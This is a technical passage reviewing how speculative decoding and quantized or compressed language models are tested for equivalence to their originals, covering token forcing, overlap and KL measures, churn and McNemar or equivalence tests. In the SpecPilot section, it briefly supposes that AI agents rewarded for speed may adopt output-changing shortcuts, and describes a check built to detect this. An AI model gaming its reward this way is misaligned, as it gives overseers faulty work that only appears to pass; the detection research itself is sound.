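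*FACT* (2026) separates disagreements between speculative and ordinary decoding that arise from the same preceding text from those that follow once the texts differ. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two methods chose the same token at 12,672 of 12,800 positions (99%) when given the same preceding text, but agreement fell to 79.9% when each continued from its own text. All 128 disagreements on the same preceding text were at near-ties, and about 92% were at exact ties. With 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods agreed at all 52,224 positions tested.

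Rounding could be used to explain any mismatch, so that explanation needs its own test. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) attributes match rates of 90% to 96% to near-ties and leaves one model out of the comparison because it inherits the guarantee, but a small bug could produce the same rates. *SpecFold* (2026), which studies models that fill in text in parallel instead of from left to right, describes a better test. Its benchmark scores also differed slightly from the baseline's, but they matched on every benchmark when the developers processed the branches one at a time instead of together, which ruled out an error in the checking logic.

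### Three levels of testing

In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) tested a new implementation in three stages, from the sampling rule alone to real models. At each stage, Chordiya ran a difference test and reported a p-value, the probability that a correct system would show a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed.

The first stage tested only steps 3 and 4. For four pairs of invented distributions over 30 tokens, Chordiya ran the rule 50,000 times and compared the results with the target probabilities. The p-values ranged from 0.225 to 0.978. A sample of this size is large enough to catch a plausible mistake such as the wrong replacement described above, which would move the probability of "dolphin" from 0.60 to 0.56, about 18 standard errors.

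The second stage tested the whole decoder with fixed tables of next-token probabilities over 48 tokens in place of the two models, which avoided the computation and rounding of real models. Greedy outputs were identical to those of ordinary decoding for drafts of one, two, four and eight tokens. For sampled outputs, a chi-squared test, which adds up the discrepancies between two sets of counts, compared about 20,950 tokens from each method and gave a p-value of 0.029. The decoder passed because Chordiya had set the threshold at 0.01, but it would have failed at the more common threshold of 0.05.

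This result is weak evidence of a bug, because the three stages include six such tests, and if they were independent, a correct system would produce at least one p-value this low about 16% of the time. It is not much reassurance that the system is correct, either. Sampling from the tables takes very little compute, so the next step would be to repeat the test with new seeds and far more tokens.

The third stage used real models from the Qwen2.5 family on 100 prompts, with up to 100 tokens per response. The test compared 9,209 tokens from speculative decoding with 9,214 from the target model alone, grouped into 201 frequency bins, and gave a p-value of 0.976. Greedy outputs of up to 200 tokens matched on all five prompts tried. Chordiya ran the greedy comparison in 32-bit arithmetic on the CPU because changing only the batch size on the laptop's GPU could shift the quantized model's logits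 by about 0.1.

A p-value of 0.976 means the test found no sign of a difference, not that the two distributions are the same with 97.6% probability. The differences it can rule out depend on the sample. Suppose that half of all tokens, by frequency, came up 10% too often and the other half 10% too rarely. The total variation distance between the two sets of token frequencies would be 0.05, and a test on a sample of this size with a gate of 0.01 would detect it only about half the time. If the models differed by that much at each position, the bound of nε would be uninformative for answers of twenty tokens. Differences in rare tokens are even harder to detect. A token that should appear nine times in the sample could appear eighteen times without much effect on the total.

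The test also pools tokens from all the prompts and ignores their order, so it could miss a difference between two systems that use the same words equally often overall but answer each prompt differently. The p-value is approximate because tokens within a response depend on one another and both methods answered the same prompts. Chordiya acknowledges that the sample "bounds, rather than eliminates" a deviation, but bounding it would require a confidence interval for the distance, which a p-value does not provide.

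The third stage is still useful because it doesn't have to establish equivalence by itself. The proof covers the rule, so the tests only have to detect mistakes in the program, and many of these, like the ones in DSD and BSP, have large effects. The tests can't detect a mistake that appears only under conditions they don't cover, such as a response longer than 200 tokens.

### Token forcing

In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite speculative decoding software to make it faster. An agent rewarded for speed may adopt a numerical shortcut that changes the output, so they needed a check that would catch this. They argue that the two usual checks are inadequate, because requiring identical outputs rejects correct systems when rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, and task accuracy has too wide a margin of error to reveal faulty systems.

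Their alternative, *token forcing*, runs the new system's finished response through the target model on the original software. The target predicts each token from the new system's preceding text, so one early difference does not make the rest of the response incomparable. A token counts as a mismatch if it isn't the target's top choice at that position. Its margin is the gap between its log-probability and the top choice's.

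The original speculative software, which Li and colleagues call stock, sets the standard. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.72% of its own tokens were mismatches, almost all near-ties. The check rejects a new system under either of two rules:

- Its mismatch rate exceeds stock's by more than 0.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence.
- It has significantly more unexplained mismatches with large margins than stock does. The threshold is twice the largest gap seen where stock first departed from ordinary decoding, rounded up. For a gap of 0.232, this means that the target rates its own choice at least 1.6 times as likely as the token produced.

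To test the token-forcing check, they built faulty systems that raised the logits of every seventh token in the vocabulary by 2, but only after the first 2,048 tokens of a response. The agents' development runs stopped at that length, so the fault appeared only in the final evaluation. On the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy changed by −1.6 points with the faulty system (95% interval −3.6 to +0.3) and by −0.3 points with a correct one (−1.6 to +0.7), so accuracy could not identify the faulty system. Token forcing could, because the correct systems for this model and a smaller one had mismatch rates of 0.73% and 0.52%, nearly the same as stock's, while the faulty ones had 2.0% and 2.4%.

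This is good evidence that accuracy is a poor check, but less is known about how small a fault token forcing can find. Raising a logit by 2 is a large fault, since it multiplies a token's odds by more than seven. The first rule also works like a difference test, so with too few tokens it would pass almost anything. All the runs used greedy decoding, so they did not test the sampling rule that the proof covers. Token forcing needs the target's weights, and it applies only when the substitute is supposed to make the same choices as the target.

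### Giving up the guarantee for speed

Every rejection slows generation, and many rejected tokens are acceptable. In the example, the software rejects "whale" a quarter of the times it is drafted, although it is a correct answer. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "random rejection" and reduces it by adding to the acceptance test a tolerance that varies with the target's uncertainty. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1, the software would accept 85% of the "whale" drafts instead of 75%. It would accept 94% of all drafts, but the output probability of "dolphin" would fall to 0.56 and that of "whale" would rise to 0.34.

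Methods of this kind are known as *lossy verification*. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) identifies the distribution these methods sample from and divides them into two groups. *Collaborative verification* samples from a mixture of the target's and the draft's distributions. *Truncation-based verification* accepts any drafted token that is likely enough under the target model, so the output follows the draft model's probabilities, restricted to the allowed tokens. For example, if the rule allows "dolphin" and "whale" but not "shark", the method gives them probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, whereas rescaling the target's own probabilities would give 0.67 and 0.33.

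Earlier work made truncation-based methods seem to lose almost no accuracy by comparing them with a target that sampled from its full vocabulary. Excluding unlikely tokens can raise accuracy by itself, so the fair comparison is with a target that uses the same exclusion and lossless checking. Against that baseline, one method lost 0.38 points on GSM8K and 6.67 on AIME. AIME has too few problems for this gap to prove much, but tests with EAGLE-3, a system that checks several drafts at once, also suggest a loss. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under typical acceptance, a truncation-based rule, averaged over settings.

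| Benchmark | Lossless, full vocabulary (%) | Lossless, same exclusion (%) | Typical acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.20 | 76.12 | 69.84 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 59.30 | 62.17 | 56.88 |
| INCLUDE (multilingual knowledge) | 35.50 | 36.73 | 27.91 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 86.00 | 86.30 | 81.40 |

In return, typical acceptance generated text 7% to 23% faster than the matched lossless method.

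Collaborative methods can do better. The main danger is a token that the draft model strongly overrates. A rule that only caps such tokens scored 75% to 76% on MBPP+, about the same as lossless decoding. Another method trains a judge to decide which rejected tokens to keep. It outscored lossless decoding on MATH over a wide range of settings, but its scores depended heavily on the judge's training data. On BFCL, it averaged 88% with a judge trained mostly on mathematics and 63% with one trained mostly on code.

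A higher score does not make these systems equivalent to the target, since their distributions differ from the target's by design. The four benchmarks also have answers that software can check, so they provide no evidence about open-ended writing or dialogue. A provider could measure the change more directly by calculating the total variation distance from the target at each token. The software already has both models' probabilities at every position, and most of these rules have a formula for the resulting distribution.

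## Quantized models held to a distributional standard

Quantization changes a model's weights, and no acceptance rule restores the original output distribution. A developer can only measure how far the distribution has moved and decide whether the change is small enough. Helcig and colleagues propose two standards. A quantized model is *task-lossless* if its benchmark scores stay within the original's variation between runs, and *distribution-lossless* if its next-token probabilities are practically indistinguishable from the original's.

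Helcig and colleagues call a quantized model task-lossless if it keeps at least 99% of the original's score, averaged over seven benchmarks. They base this threshold on run-to-run variation, since even an unquantized model's scores vary by about 1% under the recommended sampling settings that come with most open-weight models. They call a quantized model distribution-lossless if its next-token distributions overlap with the original's by about 0.99 on average.

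### Expected Acceptance Rate and KL divergence

The *Expected Acceptance Rate* is this average overlap. The developer runs both models over the same text and records the probabilities that each gives for the next token at every position:

$$\mathrm{EAR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k \min\big(p_i(k),\,q_i(k)\big)$$

Here $p_i(k)$ and $q_i(k)$ are the probabilities that the original and quantized models give to token $k$ at position $i$, and $N$ is the number of positions. The inner sum is one minus the total variation distance. It is also the probability that speculative decoding would accept a token drafted by the quantized model, which explains the name. In the dolphin example, the inner sum is 0.9.

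The formula for KL divergence, the more common measure, is:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

In the example, "dolphin" contributes 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.109, "whale" contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or −0.086, and "shark" contributes nothing, for a total of 0.023. Single terms can be negative but the total cannot, although rounding can make software report a negative total. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gave negative values at 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens for two nearly lossless 8-bit models and understated their average divergence by 19.0% and 4.4%.

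An overlap of 0.9 is easier to interpret than a KL divergence of 0.023, which means little on its own, and there is evidence that overlap is also easier to compare between studies. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most likely token changed. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. In a later test on new models, the ratio on code was sometimes about 10% below one.

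KL divergence had no such stable ratio. When small shifts in the probabilities double, total variation distance doubles too, but KL divergence quadruples, so a few large shifts can dominate its average. An average of 0.001 might come from a divergence of 0.001 at every position, or from 0.1 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. By Felicio's measurements, the average total variation distance would be about ten times as large in the first case. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the two models had different originals and were measured on different texts, KL divergence was lower for the model with more changed tokens 10.8% of the time, against 1.3% for total variation distance. With the same original and the same text, this happened with KL divergence only 0.2% of the time.

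### How few bits each standard needs

An ordinary model stores each weight in 16 bits. Helcig and colleagues round each weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid shared by a group of 128 weights. The grid has 16 values at four bits and 256 at eight. Their method, SLQ, gives each layer between two and eight bits. It first measures how much lowering the precision of each group of layers changes the output, then searches for the smallest average number of bits that meets the target.

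For the distributional target, the search uses the predicted overlap directly. For the task target, it assumes that the score falls linearly as KL divergence rises, so one measurement sets the slope. For example, if a 4-bit version had a divergence of 0.03 and kept 97% of the original's score, the search would allow a divergence of up to 0.01 for a model that must keep 99%.

| Model | Task-lossless: bits | Score kept (%) | Distribution-lossless: bits | Score kept (%) |
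|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3 | 5.70 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6 | 4.98 | 100.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1 | 5.19 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 99.1 | 6.55 | 99.9 |

Helcig and colleagues summarize these results as 3.3 bits at best for task-lossless models and 5 to 6 bits for distribution-lossless ones. But the averages for Qwen3.5-27B leave out some layers that stayed at 16 bits, so 3.30 understates the size of the whole model. The overlap target also varied by model, from 0.985 to 0.99, so not every model in the fourth column had to reach 0.99.

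The difference between the standards matters to anyone paying for hardware. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about 57 at 6.55 bits, and about 31 at 3.59 bits.

### Why the two thresholds differ

A benchmark reduces each response to right or wrong, and many changes in the probabilities never affect that result. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that grouping tokens into answers can shrink the total variation distance between two models but never increase it. Answers that change from right to wrong can also be offset in the net score by answers that change from wrong to right.

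Two existing 4-bit methods, QTIP and YAQA, kept 99.9% and 99.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's benchmark score, but the quantized models' overlaps with the original were only 0.954 and 0.962. Benchmarks can even rank quantized models in the wrong order when the goal is to match the original. The task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B scored higher than the distribution-lossless version, although it used fewer bits and had to meet a looser target.

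Qamar and colleagues found much larger gaps in 120 combinations of model, benchmark and precision. When they reduced Teuken-7B to 4 bits with an older method that treats every layer alike, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but its total variation distance from the original was 0.560. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-2B answered yes to everything at every precision, so its accuracy stayed at 62.2%, but the distance grew from 0.045 at 8 bits to 0.270 at 2 bits. These distances show that the distribution moved, but they don't establish that users would notice. They cover only the first token after the prompt, and some of the shifted probability may belong to tokens that have no bearing on the answer.

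Helcig and colleagues have evidence of a change that affects what customers pay. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and customers are charged for those tokens. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the task-lossless version wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original and a uniform 4-bit version wrote 2.9% more, although both answered slightly more problems correctly. The distribution-lossless version's average was within one token of the original's. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.86), which by itself proves little. But if the version's per-problem differences from the original vary as much as those of the other two versions, the 95% interval is about ±1.6%, which excludes an increase of 2.2%. This is one model on one benchmark, but it is the best evidence that the stricter standard has a practical benefit for users over the looser one.

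The task standard can also miss a loss on one benchmark because it uses an average. The task-lossless Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.1% of its average score but fell from 70.78% to 68.25% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so a 2.5-point loss is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

### What supports 0.99

The threshold of 0.99 is based on experiments and judgement, not on a derivation. Helcig and colleagues added random noise to the weights of six models and found that accuracy held while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. They report that a rate of 0.99 generally corresponds to a divergence well below 0.01. These results support the claim that a distribution-lossless model is also task-lossless, but they don't show that 0.98 would be too loose, or that 0.99 is close enough for uses that the benchmarks don't cover.

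A better basis for the threshold would be the reference model's own variation on the same measure. The developer could run the 16-bit model on two accepted types of GPU, or through two inference engines, and calculate the overlap between the runs. If that overlap were 0.999, a threshold of 0.99 would allow ten times the reference variation. The 1% variation in benchmark scores is a different quantity, and it matches the 1% difference allowed by a 0.99 threshold only by coincidence.

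The threshold is hard to meet. On Llama-3.1-8B, a uniform 7-bit version scored 0.989 and a uniform 8-bit version only 0.992. The choice of measure can also decide which models pass. A 5.59-bit mixed-precision version had an overlap of 0.994 and a KL divergence of 0.0039. A 6.19-bit one had less than half the divergence (0.0018) but narrowly failed, with an overlap of 0.989.

### From one token to a whole response

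At an overlap of 0.99, the bound of nε is uninformative for responses of 100 tokens or more. Linking the two models' random draws gives a slightly tighter bound. If the overlap is at least 0.99 at every position, whatever the preceding text, the draws can be linked so that two models that have agreed so far choose the same next token with probability at least 0.99. They then write identical responses of $n$ tokens with probability at least $0.99^n$, which is 90% for 10 tokens, 37% for 100 and about 0.7% for 500. The total variation distance between the models' distributions over 500-token responses is therefore at most 0.993, barely below the maximum of 1.

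The 0.7% is a guaranteed minimum, and the true overlap may be far larger. Consider two invented pairs of models that write 500 tokens, each independent of the others:

- In the first pair, the reference writes "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the substitute writes "yes" 51% of the time.
- In the second pair, the reference always writes "yes", and the substitute writes "no" 1% of the time.

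Both pairs have an overlap of 0.99 at every position. Over 500 tokens, the first pair's responses still overlap by about 0.82, because chance variation in the number of "yes" tokens is much larger than the difference between the models. The second pair's overlap is 0.007, because nearly every response from the substitute contains a "no", which the reference never produces.

The per-position distances alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that for $n$ independent positions, any upper and lower bounds based only on these distances must differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, or about 22 for 500 tokens. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) still describes Kontorovich's bounds as the best available in terms of those distances.

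KL divergence can help here because it adds up over tokens. In the first pair it is 0.0002 per token and 0.1 for the whole response, so the total variation distance cannot exceed 0.22. The distribution-lossless Qwen3-8B had an average divergence of 0.0023. If that figure held on text the original model generates, the divergence over 500 tokens would be 1.15 and the distance at most 0.76. That bound is weak but much tighter than 0.993. The quantized model could conceivably differ from the original no more than identical weights differed between Price and colleagues' two serving programs, but only a measurement on whole responses could show whether it does.

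The guarantee of 0.7% also requires an overlap of at least 0.99 at every position, whereas the Expected Acceptance Rate is an average. The average over 500 positions can be 0.99 even if the models have no overlap at five of them, and one such position is enough to reduce the overlap of the whole responses to zero. Real text can be similarly uneven. Felicio found that in answers to school mathematics problems, most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for most of the divergence. If one of those few tokens is a digit in the working, changing it matters more than replacing many words with synonyms.

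However, a large difference in wording need not affect the answer. Qwen3-8B writes about 2,350 tokens for each of these problems. At that length, the guaranteed minimum chance that the two versions produce identical text is less than one in ten billion. The distribution-lossless version still answered 93.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 94.1% for the original.

### Limits of scoring existing text

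The Expected Acceptance Rate measures how the quantized model would continue text it did not generate. Helcig and colleagues illustrate this with 15 responses that the original Qwen3-8B generated under greedy decoding. They ran these through the distribution-lossless version and compared its most likely token with the original's token at each of 6,531 positions, 98.1% of which matched. The researchers describe the 124 mismatches as minor changes of style and infer that quantization errors do not compound, because the mismatches were spread evenly through the responses.

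That inference doesn't follow, because after every mismatch the quantized model received the original's token and continued from there, so errors could not compound. Each of the 15 responses contained at least one mismatch, so the quantized model would have departed from the original in all of them if it had continued from its own tokens. Even a word swap that looks harmless can lead to a different continuation. In *FACT*, agreement fell sharply for this reason once each method continued from its own text.

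Felicio gives some evidence that the measure carries over to new text. Total variation distance on existing text predicted how many sampled draft tokens speculative decoding would accept, with an average error of 1.0% to 1.3%. But in speculative decoding the target model replaces every rejected token, so the draft model never continues from its own mistakes. A quantized model that replaces the original would continue from its mistakes, because no other model corrects them.

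The formula also covers only the original's ten most likely tokens at each position. Cutting the list like this saves a lot of storage. For a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that the full list of probabilities takes about 485 kilobytes per position and the top 60 take 480 bytes. But unless the software rescales the probabilities after the cut, any probability outside the top ten counts as disagreement, so an exact copy of the original would score 0.98 at a position where those ten tokens cover 98% of the probability. Felicio avoids this by keeping 64 tokens and pooling the rest into a single item, which understated the distance by a median of only 0.1%.

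The standard allows a difference of only 0.01, but Helcig and colleagues report rates of both 0.938 and 0.958 for what appears to be the same uniform 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. They also measure the overlap on the calibration text that guides the search, so a model may do worse on other text. Repeating the search with different calibration seeds changed the rate by no more than 0.0005. This is evidence against overfitting to particular samples, but it doesn't show how a model would do on a different kind of text.

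Finally, the measure requires token probabilities from both models, which customers of commercial services rarely see. The two models must also share a vocabulary, and a successor model may use a different one.

### Distance and harm

A small distance does not guarantee that the answers stay the same. On CausalBench, a set of questions about cause and effect, Qamar and colleagues found a total variation distance of only 0.030 between Mistral-7B and a 4-bit version, yet 78.5% of its answers changed between right and wrong. They took the answer option with the highest likelihood, so a tiny shift could reverse the choice wherever two options were nearly tied. A distance of 0.030 limits how much the first token can change under sampling, but it does not limit how often the answer changes in a system that always takes the top option.

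A larger distance does not necessarily mean a worse model. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model, with their originals. Across all the versions, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. These groups contained only 17 and 16 versions, and correlations tend to weaken over a narrow range, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. But KL divergence in these groups still tracked how often only one of the two models, the version or its original, answered a question correctly, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55.

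This makes the straight-line method for finding a task-lossless model less reliable. The line may be right on average, but for models close to the original, the predicted change in score is small compared with the noise, so a developer still has to run the benchmarks on the final model.

The compression method can also matter more than the distance. Felicio compared two versions of Gemma-3-4B with weights removed by different methods. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 on the same mathematics problems and changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

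## Compressed models claimed to be as capable as the original

Developers who release a compressed model often claim that it is as capable as the original, citing similar benchmark scores for the two. In a preprint, Singh treats this as a claim of equivalence and calculates how many questions a test needs to establish it. The test requires only a record of which questions each model got right, unlike the next-token measures in the previous section.

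### Two one-sided tests

Singh uses the standard pair of one-sided tests from generic drug testing. Both models answer the same questions, and the tester counts the losses (questions only the original got right) and the gains (questions only the compressed model got right). One test is used to rule out a net loss in accuracy as large as the margin, and the other is used to rule out a net gain that large. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy fits inside the margin.

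Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on the churn, which is the share of losses and gains together. For two equally accurate models, Singh gives the number of questions as

$$n=\frac{c\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{m^2}$$

where $c$ is the churn and $m$ the margin, both written as fractions. The 1.645 limits each test's risk of wrongly passing to 5%, and the 0.842 is meant to give a power of 80%. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the typical churn in Singh's data is 0.14. A margin of 0.02 then requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the requirement to 8,656.

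The formula overstates the power. With 2,164 questions and 14% churn, there are about 303 losses and gains combined, and the models pass only if the two counts differ by 14 or less. Two equally accurate models will pass about 60% of the time, because chance can push the difference too far in either direction. Each one-sided test has 80% power on its own, but passing both with 80% probability takes about 3,000 questions. Singh's figure is right for a customer who only wants to rule out a loss, which requires only one of the tests.

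Both figures also assume that compression did not change the model's true accuracy. If the compressed model's true accuracy is half a point lower, only 1.5 points of the margin remain, and the number of questions required rises to about 3,850. If it is a full point lower, the number rises to 8,656.

### Churn and the number of questions

Comparing the models on MMLU takes 2,164 questions if both answer the same ones. If each model answered its own random selection, it would take 7,727 questions per model, because one selection might be harder than the other.

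A benchmark's difficulty affects the number of questions the test needs only by affecting churn. Singh gives the example of GPQA, which is harder than MMLU (the original models' median accuracy was 37.3%, against 49.2% on MMLU) but needs only 749 questions because its typical churn is 4.8%.

The arithmetic is right, but this example doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark from the effect of compression quality. Of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, 1,398 come from the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and cover 2023 models that volunteers had compressed. The other 309 come from the software company Red Hat and cover its own compressed versions of Llama 3.1. All the MMLU comparisons come from the leaderboard and all the GPQA ones from Red Hat, whose models had about a third as much churn overall.

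| Benchmark | Source | Median churn (%) | Questions for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Leaderboard | 4.5 | 695 |
| GSM8K | Leaderboard | 7.7 | 1,184 |
| WinoGrande | Leaderboard | 9.2 | 1,416 |
| MMLU | Leaderboard | 14.0 | 2,164 |
| MuSR | Red Hat | 3.4 | 519 |
| BBH | Red Hat | 4.4 | 681 |
| GPQA | Red Hat | 4.8 | 749 |
| MATH | Red Hat | 14.1 | 2,186 |

Churn still differs between benchmarks within each source. Among Red Hat's models, it was about three times as high on MATH as on GPQA. Testing a carefully compressed recent model on MMLU might take far fewer than 2,164 questions, so a tester should measure churn on the two models being compared instead of relying on the table.

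*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, which introduced churn as a measure for compressed models in 2024 under the name "flips", found fewer flips on easier tasks. One 4-bit method changed 3% to 6% of results on PIQA but 8% to 16% on the harder MMLU. Answers tend to change when the model gives its top two options nearly equal probability, which is more common when its answer is wrong.

The same pattern explains why gains and losses nearly cancel. The original's wrong answers change more easily than its right ones. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 13.2% of the original's wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Without this difference, we would expect more losses than gains, because most of the original's answers may be right and a wrong answer can change to another wrong one.

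### The public record

Singh ran an equivalence test with a margin of two points, and also a difference test, on every comparison in the collection.

| | Leaderboard | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Detectably different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
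| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

Eleven comparisons were both equivalent and detectably different, so the last three rows add up to slightly more than 100%.

Most comparisons were inconclusive, largely because the tests were short. Of the leaderboard comparisons, 1,311 use MMLU, and each of these covers a single subject, with about 250 questions on average. At 14% churn, the interval on 250 questions extends 3.9 points on either side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a two-point margin whatever the result. Pooling a model's results over all 57 subjects would provide more than enough questions. Singh could not make a comparison in another 36 cases because the leaderboard had tested the original and the compressed model on different questions.

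Across the collection, the median churn was 5.4 times the median net change. The ratio was about 5.2 within each source, although Red Hat's models changed far fewer answers. This is good evidence that net scores hide a lot of change, but the ratio also depends on the number of questions in the test. If compression had no effect on true accuracy and caused 14% churn, the score would typically move by 1.6 points on 250 questions and by 0.2 points on 14,042, making churn about 9 times the net change on the short test and 66 times on the long one.

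The 145 comparisons with identical scores show the cancellation most clearly. Their median churn was 7.2%, even counting the 17 in which no result changed. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model and its original both scored 42.9% on 198 geography questions, but the compressed model missed 34 that the original got right and got right 34 that the original missed.

### McNemar's test for a loss of accuracy

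*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counts in a difference test, a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test. If two models are equally accurate, each changed result is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting at least as many losses as the tester observed.

One study tested versions of Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One version ran attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, at 8-bit precision. About 2,280 results changed, roughly 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. The net loss was only 0.79 points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 repetitions of the test.

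The last column of the table is calculated from their standard errors and gives the 90% interval that an equivalence test would use.

| Version | Churn (%) | Points lost | p-value | 90% interval for points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 1.31 | −0.02 | 0.63 | −0.14 to 0.10 |
| Original on another type of GPU | 2.73 | −0.14 | 0.92 | −0.30 to 0.02 |
| FP8 (an 8-bit format) | 8.71 | −0.04 | 0.60 | −0.35 to 0.27 |
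| 8-bit attention | 9.03 | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.48 to 1.10 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63 | 1.73 | below 0.00001 | 1.37 to 2.09 |

The version with 8-bit attention is almost certainly worse than the original, but it is equivalent at a margin of two points, though not at one. The 4-bit version lost less than two points in this sample but fails the equivalence test at that margin because the confidence interval for its loss extends to 2.09 points. The FP8 version would pass even at half a point. With 250 questions instead of 25,282, McNemar's test would fail to detect the 4-bit version's loss about four times in five.

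Pooling the benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. A version with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall (p = 0.21), but a test of the largest drop on any single benchmark gave p = 0.014. Kübler and colleagues therefore flag a model if any of three tests, each combining the benchmarks differently, detects a loss. This catches more kinds of damage, but if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 15%.

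The largest measured drop in score probably came from the serving program. A 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.70% under vLLM, compared with 57.15% for the original, but the drop was much smaller in a spot check of the same weights in another program.

### Sixteen published claims

Singh also audited claims of equivalence in papers on compression methods, model cards, and documentation for serving software. Of 17 candidate claims, 16 met the audit's rules for inclusion. None of these stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original's score that the compressed model kept.

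None of the 16 released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, although three released them for other tasks. These results would fit in a file of a few megabytes, and without them only the developer can count the losses and gains.

Singh could assess eleven of the sixteen claims, and ten of those evaluations used more questions than Singh's formula requires for a two-point margin. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used compression method, which used 1,838 questions when the formula requires 2,010. Allowing for both one-sided tests raises that requirement to about 2,780, and the other ten evaluations still exceed their requirements after the same adjustment. Of the five claims Singh could not assess, four came from sources that gave too little information, in some cases because the main evidence was a chart without numbers, and the fifth concerned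 a kind of score that the formula does not cover.

An evaluation can be large enough and still fail an equivalence test, and Singh did not have the question-by-question results needed to run one. No source reported its own churn rates, so the requirements use rates from the 1,707 comparisons. For two papers on pruning, which deletes weights, those rates came from quantized models.

An earlier version of the audit was harsher. It treated the largest change each source reported as that source's margin, and by that standard four of twelve evaluations were too small. Singh withdrew the result because a developer who measures a loss of 0.15 points has not promised to stay within that amount. The final count depends on a two-point margin that Singh had registered beforehand but none of the developers had adopted.

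Language models extracted the claims from the sources in two separate passes, and Singh resolved disagreements between the passes without a second human reader. The sixteen sources are also too few, and were not chosen randomly enough, to estimate how common these omissions are.

### Results that depend on the calibration sample

Claims about a compression method are usually based on one compressed copy of each model. GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, both use a small calibration sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh tested whether the choice of sample could change which method performed better.

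The experiment used four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. For each model, Singh drew five calibration samples of 128 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, from the same collection of web text and used them with both methods. At 4 bits, which method scored better depended on the calibration sample in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 questions and many of the differences were within sampling error. The other two, on MMLU, are much stronger evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ was 4.7 points ahead of GPTQ with one sample and 1.8 points behind with another. The standard error of each difference was about 0.4 points.

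Some reversals are expected when two methods are close. If each sample were equally likely to favour either method, five samples would include at least one reversal 94% of the time. Averaging over the five samples gave a more stable ranking. When Singh resampled the questions and the calibration samples, this ranking changed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight combinations.

The MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B compressed with GPTQ varied by 4.0 points across the five calibration samples, twice the margin Singh used in the audit. Two files with the same model name, method and number of bits but different calibration samples could therefore get opposite results in an equivalence test against the original, so a pass for one does not cover the other.

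Net scores were especially uninformative in these comparisons between two compressed models. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two methods' average scores were 0.58 points apart, but 17.7% of results differed. With that many differing results, even Singh's formula requires 2,730 questions.

### Churn without compression

Singh's experiment does not measure the reference variation in churn, because the released results cover ten compressed versions but only one run of the original for each combination of model and benchmark. The comparisons from public records also use one run of each model.

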